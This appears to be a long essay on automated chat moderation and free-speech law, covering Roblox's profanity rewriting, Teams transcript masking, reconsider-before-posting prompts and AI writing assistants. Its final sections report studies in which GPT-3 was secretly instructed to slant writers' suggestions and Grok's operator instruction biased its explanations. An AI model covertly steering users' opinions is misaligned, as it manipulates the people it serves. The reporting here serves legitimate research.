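### What the new wording can hide

Suppose a player, Dan, keeps following a girl, Ava, around a game after she asked him to stop. Ava types, "Get the hell away from me, you creepy bastard." The versions below are invented, and Roblox's software might handle her message better.

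| Treatment | What the other players read | What they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Masking everything | "###############" | Ava wrote something forbidden. |
| Masking the swear words | "Get the #### away from me, you creepy #######." | Ava is angry and finds Dan creepy. |
| Deleting | "Get away from me." | Ava wants Dan to leave. |
| Replacing | "Give me some space, silly!" | Ava and Dan may be joking. |

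The last version turns an angry refusal into teasing and drops the accusation. A friend who might have stepped in now has less reason to. If Ava's parents later see a screenshot, the exchange will seem friendly, and Dan can say she never seriously objected. Roblox may have kept the original, but her parents don't have it. Ava also gets a violation on her record for swearing, while Dan, who typed nothing rude, gets none.

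A row of hash marks gives the other players less information than a rewritten message, but it doesn't mislead them about what Ava wrote. They can see that something is missing and ask her about it. The notice that accompanies a rewritten message helps, but players can learn from it only that the wording has changed, not how much.

Rewriting works much better for the monster warning, because the swearing adds only emphasis and the friend needs the rest of the sentence immediately. Roblox could reduce the risk in cases like Ava's by highlighting the replaced words, or by letting the sender cancel the new version before anyone reads it. The author Milton describes had a similar choice: he had to accept a licenser's changes, but he could decide not to publish the book. Cancelling a message would take a second or two, though, which matters in a fast game.

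In Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*, Glyn Moody accepts that parents may welcome the feature but calls it "a dangerous proof of concept". His main worry is that others could use the technique to promote "social harmony" by changing the substance of people's posts as well as their tone. Such a system could show the changed version only to others, without the writers ever finding out.

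Roblox discloses its rewriting with a notice and rewrites only profanity, so Moody's criticism is a prediction about other systems. But a company could remove the notice without changing how the rewriting works. Roblox also says its long-term goal is to stop using hash marks entirely, which would require something else to show in place of slurs and threats. Replacing a threat with a polite message would mislead the recipient about what the sender did.

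### Compelled speech

If a government in the United States required this kind of rewriting, the requirement would face a constitutional objection as compelled speech as well as prior restraint. The First Amendment protects people from being made by the state to say or carry its words.

In the leading case on compelled speech, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a public school could not make pupils salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), it ruled for a New Hampshire man who had covered the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his car's number plate. In a 1988 case about a law requiring professional fundraisers to tell donors how much of their money had reached charity, the Court reasoned that forcing speakers to add words changes what they are saying.

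A law that turned Ava's sentence into "Give me some space, silly!" would stop her words and also make her appear to say something else. The objection is weaker for "Hurry up!", because the player typed both words.

The state could argue that a notice prevents anyone from attributing the new words to the player. A dissenting justice made a similar point in *Wooley*, suggesting that drivers could add a bumper sticker disagreeing with the motto. The majority ruled for the driver anyway, so a notice might not make the law constitutional.

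None of this binds Roblox, which is a private company. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private operator does not become part of the state just by hosting other people's speech. A player could try to show that officials had pushed Roblox into rewriting messages, but there is little public evidence of this. Roblox told Ofcom that by describing its safety measures, which include rewriting, it was not conceding that the law required all of them.

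Officials have pressed Roblox hard, but mostly over contact between adults and children. In August 2026 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from the company. eSafety had found in tests that adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Roblox agreed to prevent such contact, make children's accounts private by default and hire an outside auditor. The regulator's list of commitments does not mention swearing. The same month, US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) demanded Roblox's internal documents, writing that "children on your platform are hurting".

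Private law offers players a little protection against false attribution. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a writer who deliberately alters a quotation can be liable for defamation if doing so materially changes its meaning. The false version must also damage the speaker's reputation, but software that makes players sound more polite will rarely do that.

A company that rewrites messages also takes a legal risk, because Section 230 shields a service from lawsuits over its users' words but not over its own. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court gave the example of a website that loses its immunity by removing the "not" from a user's statement that somebody "did not steal the artwork", in order to make it libellous. Roblox therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to keep its changes small.

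### A phone number cannot be recalled

The case for acting in advance is strongest for the personal information that Roblox blocks. Suppose a ten-year-old types her phone number to a man pretending to be eleven. Once he has read it, he can text her outside Roblox, where the company can't filter his messages. Roblox can delete the message and ban him, and a court can send him to prison, but he or anyone he gave the number to will still have it.

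Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has warned that predators meet children in games and then "move children to private messaging services", DW reports. Kaushik and Hasan recorded a player panicking because someone had texted her and claimed to know where she lived. By then, her friends could do little more than urge her to block the number.

Blocking a child's phone number resembles the exception in *Near* for the sailing dates of troop ships, since punishing a newspaper after it published a date would not undo the disclosure to the enemy. Defamation is different because a correction or damages can repair at least part of the harm. Blocking the number also removes almost nothing from public debate.

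Roblox's filtering also blocks harmless exchanges between children. Roblox acknowledges that players share personal information for many innocent reasons, such as building a friendship, and that these are hard to tell apart from the rare dangerous ones. It therefore blocks all the personal information it detects by default, relaxing the rule only for adults and for players aged 13 to 17 who have verified each other as trusted. Two ten-year-old friends can't swap phone numbers, and a frightened child who types her address to ask for help may find that nobody can read it. For young children the restriction still seems justified, because real friends can usually exchange numbers some other way.

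Watching suspicious players more closely could reduce the need to screen everyone so strictly. Kaushik and Hasan found that a small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages, and they suggest reserving slower, more capable models for users the filter has repeatedly caught. Roblox already runs a tool called Sentinel that looks for early signs of child endangerment. The company says it caught nearly 70% of such cases early, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. But closer monitoring can't replace blocking, because a predator with a new account has no history to examine and may need only one message.

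Irreversible harm is a much weaker reason for rewriting "Hurry tf up!" A child who reads a swear word can report the sender or ask a parent about it, and Roblox can respond with a warning or a time-out. The danger of predators isn't a reason to want polite chat in a children's game, though Roblox may have other good reasons.

Taken far enough, the argument can also justify stopping all conversation wherever a filter isn't reliable. In September 2025 Roblox turned off in-game chat in Saudi Arabia, and chat has since stayed off in most of the Middle East for users of all ages. Mohamed El Sheakh, who manages Roblox's business in the region, told PocketGamer.biz that the decision was "proactive" but came from working closely with regulators, including Saudi Arabia's media authority. He said chat would remain off until the company's Arabic moderation was closer to the standard of its English moderation.

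Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, said in *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (The National, 2026) that Arabic was harder to moderate at scale, especially when the software has to understand how people are using the language. In *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, Al Shouk (November 2026) reported that the problem remained and that chat was off entirely in the United Arab Emirates, so even adults playing together there can't use it.

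## Meeting software that masks words and warns speakers

Blackstone's rule against previous restraints concerned publications. He had little reason to extend it to spoken words, since no official could have approved every sentence of a conversation before anyone heard it. Online meetings have changed this, because a program carries each speaker's voice to the listeners and can process the sound on the way or turn it into text.

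Bhagwat (2016), in *Posner, Blackstone, and Prior Restraints on Speech*, disagrees with judges who say that the First Amendment originally banned only prior restraints. When the amendment took effect in 1791, speech meant talking in person without a microphone. If freedom of speech had meant only freedom from advance censorship, Bhagwat argues, it would have protected speakers from something that could not happen. Albert Gallatin, a congressman, made much the same point in 1798 when opposing the law against false and malicious writing about the government. The only ways he could think of to restrain speech in advance were to "seal the mouths or to cut the tongues" of the citizens.

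Bhagwat allows one exception, the licensing of plays in Shakespeare's England, which was practical because actors speak from a script. Officials could also require permission for an event, as Birmingham did for marches, or for a particular activity. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), a Texas court ordered a union president not to recruit members without an organiser's card. Neither the card requirement nor the order could physically stop him from talking, and he gave his speech anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his contempt conviction.

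Bhagwat also thought that modern communication, like old-fashioned speech, is too plentiful for anyone to control in advance. That is true of human censors, but upload filters already check far more material than people could. Timing is the harder problem in live conversation. A program can't recognise a word until the speaker has said most of it, so it would have to delay the sound to remove the word. Broadcasters use a delay of several seconds, but two people talking to each other with such a delay would constantly interrupt one another. Meeting tools therefore mostly change the written version of what people say, or try to influence what they say next.

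### A word that everyone hears and the transcript hides

Microsoft Teams can show live captions to anyone who turns them on, and can produce a transcript with speakers' names and times. It may replace swear words with asterisks in either one, but as Laptop Mag pointed out, it does not bleep them out of the audio.

Different people control the masking in captions and in transcripts. In June 2023 csano (2023), a Microsoft employee writing on the company's blog, announced a switch that let each user turn off the caption filter, which stayed on for everyone else. The following February an anonymous user (2024), in *Closed captions blocking technical terms that can also be used as slurs*, complained that Teams was masking the word "dyke" in calls about environmental work and that hearing-impaired colleagues who relied on the captions were struggling to follow.

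In mid-2026, Microsoft stopped masking profanity in live captions by default. Microsoft's *Profanity filter disabled by default for live captions* (2026) explains that the change applies to people who have never chosen a setting, and gives accuracy, accessibility and regional rules, including the EU's, as reasons. Transcripts are still masked by default, but according to Microsoft's *Admins can control profanity filtering in meeting transcripts* (2026), an organisation's administrators have been able to turn masking off since October 2026. Each meeting follows the policy assigned to its organiser, so a visitor from another company can't change the setting.

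| Version of the words | Who controls masking | If nobody changes a setting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nobody, because Teams does not mask it | Unmasked | Lost, unless someone records the meeting |
| Live captions | Each participant, for their own screen | Unmasked | Teams deletes them |
| Transcript | The organiser's administrators | Masked | Teams stores it |

The transcript, which is the version that lasts, is therefore the one that Teams masks by default. Suppose an employee reports that a colleague called her an obscene name in a meeting. Everyone present heard it, and people using captions may have read it, but the transcript shows only asterisks next to his name. An investigator can play the recording if there is one. If the meeting was transcribed but not recorded, the investigator has to rely on what people remember, and the colleague can claim that he used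 a milder word and wasn't talking about her.

The asterisks show that something is missing, whereas Roblox's rewriting can attribute milder words to the speaker. Masking is hardly a prior restraint here, since the audience in the room has already heard the speaker. People who read the record later miss the masked words. But a deaf participant relies on the captions during the meeting itself, and until 2026 she received less than her hearing colleagues did unless she found the right setting.

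An employer may still have good reasons to mask a transcript. The transcript can circulate for years among people who weren't at the meeting, and a swear word that passed unnoticed in conversation looks worse on paper. Masking protects both the speaker and the reader from that embarrassment. But the speaker can't choose to keep the original word, even when it was a technical term.

### Warnings that arrive after the words

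Companies that handle confidential information often use data loss prevention software, which looks for data such as card numbers and stops employees from sending it. The software works well for typed messages. Webex's *Collaboration without compromise* describes a version that blocks chat messages and files so the recipient does not see them "even for a second".

A spoken version can't guarantee this. AGAT Software's *Real Time Audio DLP for Microsoft Teams*, a 2021 product announcement, describes software that transcribes a call as people talk and searches the text for sensitive keywords. When it finds one, it logs the event and sends the speaker a message during the meeting suggesting how to avoid further risk. By then the other participants have heard the keyword, so the tool can only prevent what the speaker would have said next.

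How much the software prevents depends on its speed, and the announcement gives no response time. A person might take eight seconds to read out a sixteen-digit card number. If the software detected the words "card number" and displayed a warning within two seconds, the speaker could stop before saying most of the digits. A warning after ten seconds would come too late, but the log would still show the employer who had disclosed the number. A slow tool would therefore work more like subsequent punishment than prior restraint.

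Microsoft says a related Teams feature scans shared screens for bank account, passport and similar numbers, alerts the presenter and the organiser, and asks the presenter to stop sharing. Neowin's *No more slip-ups* adds that the other participants are not told, and that the feature does not block the screen because a false positive would disrupt the meeting. This concern is stronger for speech, because a wrongly silenced speaker may lose the chance to answer a question before the conversation moves on. Microsoft also says the feature does not detect fast-moving content or text in languages other than English.

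Other live warnings concern style. Microsoft's Speaker Coach shows a speaker tips during a meeting. The University of Wolverhampton's *Speaker Coach* gives the examples of talking too fast and saying "you guys", for which the software suggests a gender-neutral replacement. The speaker can ignore the tip or turn the tool off, and Microsoft says that nobody else sees the live tips and that transcripts do not include them. This privacy matters because an employee would have a much stronger reason to obey if she knew that her manager received a count of every "you guys".

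Some software changes the sound before it reaches listeners. Microsoft says that Teams removes echo, suppresses background noise and improves distorted speech, among other things. None of these is meant to alter what the person says. But software in the same position could also change a worker's accent or make a furious caller sound calm, without changing the words. Call-centre staff who deal with abuse all day might be grateful. But the caller would have a fair complaint if the agent heard mild annoyance and gave the problem a low priority.

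### Asking before intervening

Most of these tools act without consulting anyone in the meeting. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative at the University of Minnesota in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*. They first asked nine participants to design a "virtual co-host" that would help everyone take part in a video meeting. The participants tended to want a co-host that checked with people before acting and gave any criticism privately.

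The researchers then built one for the chat service Discord. It followed fixed rules and measured only how long each person spoke, although it told participants vaguely that it would be "observing conversational dynamics". It worked in three steps:

1. It observed the meeting for at least eight minutes. If someone other than the host had by then spoken more than twice or less than half the average, it moved to the next step. Otherwise it waited until halfway through the meeting.
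2. It privately asked the quieter participants whether they felt able to express themselves, whether other people's behaviour was holding them back, and whether they had any anonymous advice for the host.
3. If an answer pointed to a problem, it privately sent the host some suggestions and a chart of speaking times. If the problem was other people's behaviour, it also sent a message to whoever had talked most. It held each message until the recipient's microphone had been inactive for at least five seconds.

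Sixty-eight students took part in twelve groups of four to seven. Each group imagined being adrift in a lifeboat and had thirty minutes to rank fifteen items by importance for survival. Seven groups had the co-host and five did not. In the first five groups with the co-host, the full intervention happened only twice, once because a participant had typed the wrong answer. The researchers therefore triggered it by hand in the last two groups. They later interviewed eighteen people who had dealt with it.

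Almost all the interviewees preferred the co-host to ask before intervening. Some worried that it would misread them. But when the researchers told them to assume that it could read their feelings perfectly, they still wanted to be asked so that they could decide for themselves whether it contacted the host, and a more accurate classifier would not resolve that objection.

But the quieter people, on whose behalf the co-host would act, expressed this preference most clearly. The study did not test how people feel about software that asks before masking or blocking their own words. They would probably want to be asked about that too, but a speaker who wants to say something abusive will usually tell the software to let the words through. Asking the speaker works best against mistakes, such as a card number read out by accident.

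The criticism had little effect on the people who received it. One host did 68.7% of the talking and finished the meeting in about thirteen minutes, compared with a median of twenty-eight, yet thought everyone had been consulted. Two of the three talkative participants interviewed had missed every message. Groups with the co-host nevertheless rated their meetings better on several measures, which Houtti and colleagues put down to a placebo effect. The difference in ratings is itself uncertain, because the statistical tests treated the participants as independent although they had shared only twelve meetings.

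The researchers suggest making future warnings harder to ignore, for example by preventing people from unmuting until they acknowledge the feedback and say they intend to act on it. This would turn a suggestion into a condition for speaking. It also closely resembles Gallatin's sealed mouth, except that the speaker can unseal it by clicking a button. That might be a minor irritation in a student exercise, but in a meeting about redundancies, the employer would be requiring an employee to make a promise before she could object.

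### Speech law at work

The First Amendment gives that employee no claim against a private company, which can usually decide what software its staff must use and what they may say in meetings. A few states give private employees more protection than the Constitution does. Connecticut, for example, lets some of them sue if their employer disciplines them for speech that the First Amendment would protect against the government.

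Federal labour law also protects some conversations. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It does not cover supervisors or independent contractors, and it usually does not protect purely personal complaints. The Act forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who use this right, so it can apply even before anyone has spoken. A company whose meeting software warned staff each time they mentioned a union would probably violate the Act even if it never punished anyone.

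Swearing does not always remove the protection. In *NLRB v. Pier Sixty* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that a catering company had unlawfully fired a server over a Facebook post. He had obscenely cursed his supervisor and the supervisor's family and urged colleagues to vote for a union. The court considered the case close to the limit. In a similar dispute over an outburst in a Teams meeting, the exact words and their context could decide whether the worker kept the job, and a masked transcript would omit some of those words.

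Public employees have First Amendment rights against their employer, though weaker ones than other citizens have. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court protected a teacher whose school board had fired him for criticising it in a letter to a newspaper. The Court weighed his interest in commenting on public matters against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), however, it held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Suppose a clerk in the city's housing department says that the building inspector took a bribe from the tenant's landlord. If her job includes reporting misconduct, she may have to rely on whistleblower laws rather than the First Amendment.

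Both cases concerned an employer's reaction to one person's words, whereas *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) concerned a rule made in advance. Congress had barred federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work. The employees who challenged the ban included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a microbiologist who reviewed dance performances.

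The Court ruled for the plaintiffs. It held that the government needs a stronger justification for such a rule than for disciplining one employee, because the rule affects many people and "chills potential speech before it happens". The government had to show that the speech would necessarily affect its actual operations enough to outweigh the interests of the employees and their potential audiences. The government had little evidence of misconduct by employees of the plaintiffs' rank. The ban would hardly meet the definition of a prior restraint in *Alexander*, because employees could still speak without payment, but the Court treated its effect on future speech as a reason for greater suspicion.

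If the city installed software that muted the word "bribe" on every employee's calls, the clerk could argue that it was worse than the federal ban because it would stop the words themselves and apply to all staff, including those who had done nothing wrong. *Garcetti* would still be a serious obstacle for much of what she says in staff meetings. Her argument would be stronger if the software also covered a lunchtime union meeting she joined from her work account. The city could defend masking swear words in a transcript much more easily, since her colleagues would have heard every word, although the asterisks might later make it harder for her to prove exactly what she had reported.

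## Prompts that ask a writer to reconsider before posting

Microsoft's Speaker Coach gives a tip after the speaker has said the words. Software for written messages can give advice earlier, while the words are still a draft. When the tenant presses send on "The damned building inspector took a bribe from my landlord," a classifier scores the sentence. If the score passes the cut-off, the tenant sees a prompt to review the message and can edit it, delete it or send it unchanged.

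ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, recommends prompts that ask writers to reconsider before posting in *Hateful Comment Interstitial*, part of its design guide, and gives TikTok's as an example. The prompts interrupt impulsive reactions, but they also slow users down and break their train of thought. ADL also describes a version that gives the writer only one chance to rethink each comment.

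### The trial on Twitter

The best evidence on prompts comes from a randomised trial that Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) ran on Twitter, now X. Yang and Fratamico worked for the company, and Katsaros was at Yale Law School. The trial covered 219,052 users over six weeks in 2021. One group saw a prompt when a classifier flagged a reply they were about to post, and the control group did not.

| What the writer did | Out of 100 prompts |
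|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Revised it and made it milder | 8 |
| Revised it without making it milder | 14 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |

About 83 of every 100 flagged replies therefore went out unchanged or with edits that made them no milder. Comparison with the control group measures the effect better, because someone who cancels one rude reply can write another. Prompted users posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. Their total number of replies did not change, so the prompts do not seem to have driven people out of conversations, although a few could have left without noticeably changing the average.

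The prompt may also have affected later behaviour. Fewer of the prompted users went on to write five flagged tweets, though the difference is given as 12.9% in the paper's table and 20% in its discussion.

In Twitter's earlier tests, 34% of prompted people revised their reply or didn't send it, NY1 (2021) reported. The company admitted that it had sometimes prompted people unnecessarily, because its software could not recognise friendly exchanges that contained offensive language. In the later trial, annotators judged that 5% of the flagged tweets were not toxic.

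### Prompts and their rivals since 2021

Dating apps adopted the idea early. Match Group's *Tinder Introduces Are You Sure?* announced a prompt trained on messages that members had reported, and said the prompt had reduced inappropriate language by more than 10% in early testing. Match Group later said that a fifth of people who receive its prompts reconsider their messages, which could mean anything from changing a word to deleting the message. In March 2026 the company announced that large language models would help the prompt detect a harmful tone as well as keywords, according to Mediaweek's *Tinder unveils biggest product overhaul in years at Sparks 2026 keynote* (2026).

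Researchers have recently tested other ways to reduce abuse, with mixed results. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a chatbot talked to Reddit users who had already posted toxic comments, but their later comments were not significantly less toxic. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) had more success with automated public replies to insults on Reddit. Replies that expressed appreciation worked best. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) reports slightly lower toxicity scores among users the platform had encouraged to be curious, but the scores were already low.

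These trials used different measures, so they don't show whether a prompt works better than a reply. They still matter to the legal argument because a company that can reduce insults by replying to them publicly has less need to read everyone's drafts.

One defence of prompts is that abuse silences people too. Ofcom's *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025) says abuse can keep women and girls from expressing themselves or even doing their jobs. If so, reducing abuse should lead to more speech. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, hiding offensive content did not make people participate more. But Nextdoor members use their real names, and the result may not hold for a journalist who receives hundreds of threats from strangers.

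### Offering a rewording in the middle of an argument

A prompt can also offer the writer replacement words. Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), a study run in October 2022 with 1,574 people in the United States. Each participant chatted online about gun laws with someone who disagreed. In some conversations, chosen at random, one of the two people had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model.

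The assistant stopped that person's first message of more than four words, and then one on every other turn. It did this whatever the tone, so it needed no classifier. It offered three rewordings, in random order:

- One restated the partner's point to show that the writer had understood it.
- One acknowledged that the partner could legitimately hold a different view.
- One made the message more polite.

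The writer could send any of these, edit them, or send the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

The partners, who received the reworded messages, benefited most. When the writer had received at least one suggestion, partners rated how understood and respected they felt 4 percentage points higher than in comparable conversations without the assistant. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents in general, and about 6 points higher in conversations with all four planned suggestions. People who used the assistant did not rate the conversation more highly, but they too became more willing to respect opponents.

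The assistant did not change participants' opinions of gun laws more than an ordinary conversation did. Argyle and colleagues found none of its other effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Only 44% of participants were in conversations that ran to full length, so the 6-point figure is valid only if the suggestions did not influence who left early.

Argyle and colleagues also checked that the rewordings kept to the same topics as the originals, but that doesn't prove the meaning stayed the same. The accepted versions contained more hedges, which can weaken a claim without changing its subject. The tenant's accusation might become "I see why you trust the inspector, but I think he may have taken a bribe." This is more polite and perhaps more persuasive, but it now expresses only a suspicion.

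On Twitter, people revised or cancelled 31% of flagged replies after a plain question, whereas writers in this experiment accepted the assistant's ready-made wording about two-thirds of the time. The settings were very different, since the participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for a study and many Twitter users were presumably in the middle of a quarrel. Clicking on a finished sentence is also much easier than writing a new one.

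A writer's acceptance of new wording is weak evidence that it expresses what they meant. The 1,501 writers in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their political opinions or emotions. Yet they routinely preferred the AI text to their own, even though it changed how readers saw both.

### How much of the case against prior restraint applies

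A prompt does well on most of Emerson's considerations. The delay lasts a few seconds, the writer knows about it, and the audience can still get the original words. A writer who presses send again publishes first and answers for it afterwards, which is all Blackstone asked for. A prompt also falls outside the definition in *Alexander*, because it doesn't forbid any communication.

Prompts to reconsider do badly on breadth, because the software has to inspect every draft to find the few it will question. The company may also learn what people decided not to say, whereas a person who mutters an insult and thinks better of it normally leaves no record. On Twitter, writers cancelled 9% of flagged replies, so nobody there read them, but Twitter's classifier had already processed them.

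Wrong flags do much less harm when writers can override them. At the trial's rates, a million prompts would include about 50,000 for replies that annotators considered harmless. If the writers of those replies reacted like everyone else, they would cancel 4,500 and revise 11,000. A filter that blocked everything it flagged would stop all 50,000.

The other 950,000 replies would mostly be lawful too, at least in the United States, where the First Amendment protects much rude speech. A prompt is therefore an attempt to talk people out of lawful speech. This alone doesn't make prompts objectionable, because a friend reading over the tenant's shoulder might do the same, and even officials may try to persuade people.

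A prompt becomes a problem when its advice sounds like an order. Twitter asked users, "Want to review this before Tweeting?", while ADL's guide suggests telling users that their words may violate the platform's policies. A user who sees that warning may expect a penalty for posting anyway, even if the company plans none. Rhode Island also asked only for cooperation in its letters to book distributors, but the distributor who received them reasonably took them as a threat. A large "Edit" button beside a small grey "Send anyway" button would also pressure users to revise.

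### Whose drafts the software questions

Wrong flags affect some groups more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the problem was the labelling of the training data, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

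Classifiers make similar mistakes with slang. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), one classifier marked 7.81% of harmless examples of queer slang as toxic, and another marked 31.16%. Some of the flagged examples contained terms from drag culture, such as "throw shade".

Reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities judge 300 posts containing three such words. Their judgments matched poorly with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for rating toxicity. For two of the three words, the scores were closer to what people would report if the author were outside the group.

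The annotators also disagreed with one another, so no classifier could match all of them. Their agreement, averaged over the questions, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 across the three words, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Newer software has not clearly solved the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on the same 300 posts, and none reliably agreed with the communities' judgement. All did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Explaining the difference between reclaimed and hateful uses changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The eight included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the best models, so current ones may do better.

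This evidence favours prompts over blocking. If members of a community can't agree on whether a post is hateful, it makes sense to ask the writer, who at least knows who is speaking and what they meant. But the burden of being asked adds up. Someone whose everyday slang triggers a notice on nearly a third of their harmless messages will probably learn either to ignore the notices or to write differently. In the second case, the company would count a successful revision when the writer had only learned to avoid their own dialect. These studies tested classifiers on stored posts, so they don't show how often people change their writing in response.

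Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also seem unjustified to users who are defending themselves against abuse. If Ava, the girl in the Roblox example, told Dan in strong language to leave her alone, she would get the same prompt a bully gets. She could still send her own words, whereas Roblox would rewrite them.

Suggested wording may not help Ava much. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) describes a tool that helps people respond to online hate. Its ten users liked it overall, but found that generic or very empathetic suggestions sometimes clashed with their own voice. Ava might not want to sound understanding either, but ten people are too few to show how common this problem is.

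### When a prompt becomes a restraint

A company can turn a prompt into a restraint by removing the writer's option to override it, which may require only a change of setting. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a Reddit tool that lets volunteer moderators write rules for drafts. A rule can show the writer a message, prevent posting, or do both. One example rule shows a message and blocks a post until its title ends with a question mark. That rule is easy to satisfy, but the same mechanism could block any post that names a building inspector. *The Language of Approval* (2025) notes that the tool can also send a post to moderators for review.

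Keeping a record against the user is a less visible change. A company can count prompts anonymously to find out whether they work. But if it adds each flagged draft to the writer's file, the safest course is never to type the words, which would chill even people who never intended to send them. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Tinder already lets automated tools filter chats and human staff review them, although that doesn't mean it holds withdrawn drafts against anyone.

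Under a draft law that China published in July 2026, online services would have to preserve data about the abusive content they detect and notify the authorities, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026). If a service ran its detection on drafts, a person who took the prompt's advice and deleted an insult might still appear in a report to the authorities.

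A prompt would also become a restraint if writers were penalised for posting anyway, but only if the penalty was for ignoring the prompt. ADL's guide says that users may post anyway, "accepting the outcome". A moderator who later removes the message for breaking a rule is imposing ordinary punishment after publication. But if the company suspends the writer for overriding the notice, even though the message was permitted, it is punishing disobedience. The Birmingham marchers were similarly punished for defying an injunction that they were not allowed to contest.

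In Britain, Ofcom's guidance of November 2025 recommends prompts and "timeouts" for users who repeatedly try to abuse a platform to target victims. It lists these as separate measures, but if a service counted every overridden prompt as an attempt at abuse, a user with an unusual dialect could lose access after a series of false positives. Ofcom's earlier draft proposed prompts for detected misogyny and nudity as well as illegal abuse, so the measure would also apply to lawful posts.

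SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* points out that the guidance is voluntary. But Ofcom plans to report on individual companies' progress in summer 2027 and may then recommend a stronger law, so companies are under some official pressure to use the prompts. If Parliament made them compulsory, a user could challenge the requirement under Article 10 of the European Convention. The government could defend a prompt that lets users post anyway much more easily than a rule that made companies record or punish their decision to do so.

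## Writing assistants that suggest the next words

Predictive text appears while the writer is still in the middle of a sentence, earlier than a prompt to reconsider, which appears once the message is finished. When the tenant pauses after "The damned building inspector", the software offers "came by today" in grey, and the tenant can accept the words with one key or keep typing. Phone keyboards have long suggested single words, and email programs and word processors now suggest whole phrases. Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge offer the feature by default, according to *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025).

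### How a slant gets into a suggestion

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the preceding words and the text the model was trained on. The software picks a likely word, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation until it has a phrase. Suppose the model gives "came" a 20% chance after "The damned building inspector" and "took" a 1% chance, because people write about inspectors' visits more often than about their bribes. The software will then usually suggest a phrase about a visit to the tenant, even if nobody at the company has an opinion about inspectors.

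Later training on people's ratings can add another slant. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* suggests that raters may prefer text that sounds confident and upbeat.

The operator's standing instructions can also bias a model's output. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain other people's posts. They gave Grok 78 posts about abortion, half on each side, and Grok supported the anti-abortion posts more often than the others. The researchers traced most of the difference to one line in X's instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". When they removed that line, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The study tested explanations of posts, but an operator could give a writing assistant a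 similar instruction.

### Experiments with assistants built to take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of biased suggestions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either for or against social media's being good for society.

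A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, letter by letter, as if a colleague were typing. At first, when writers argued strongly against the side the model was meant to support, its suggestions did too. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Independent raters judged that 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

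Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had about as large an effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the fastest writers' posts shifted the most towards the assistant's view. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and a difference remained among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

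The assistant also shifted writers' opinions, though less than it shifted their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Few had noticed the slant. Only 10% of writers whose opinions matched the model's slant, and 30% of those whose opinions didn't, disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

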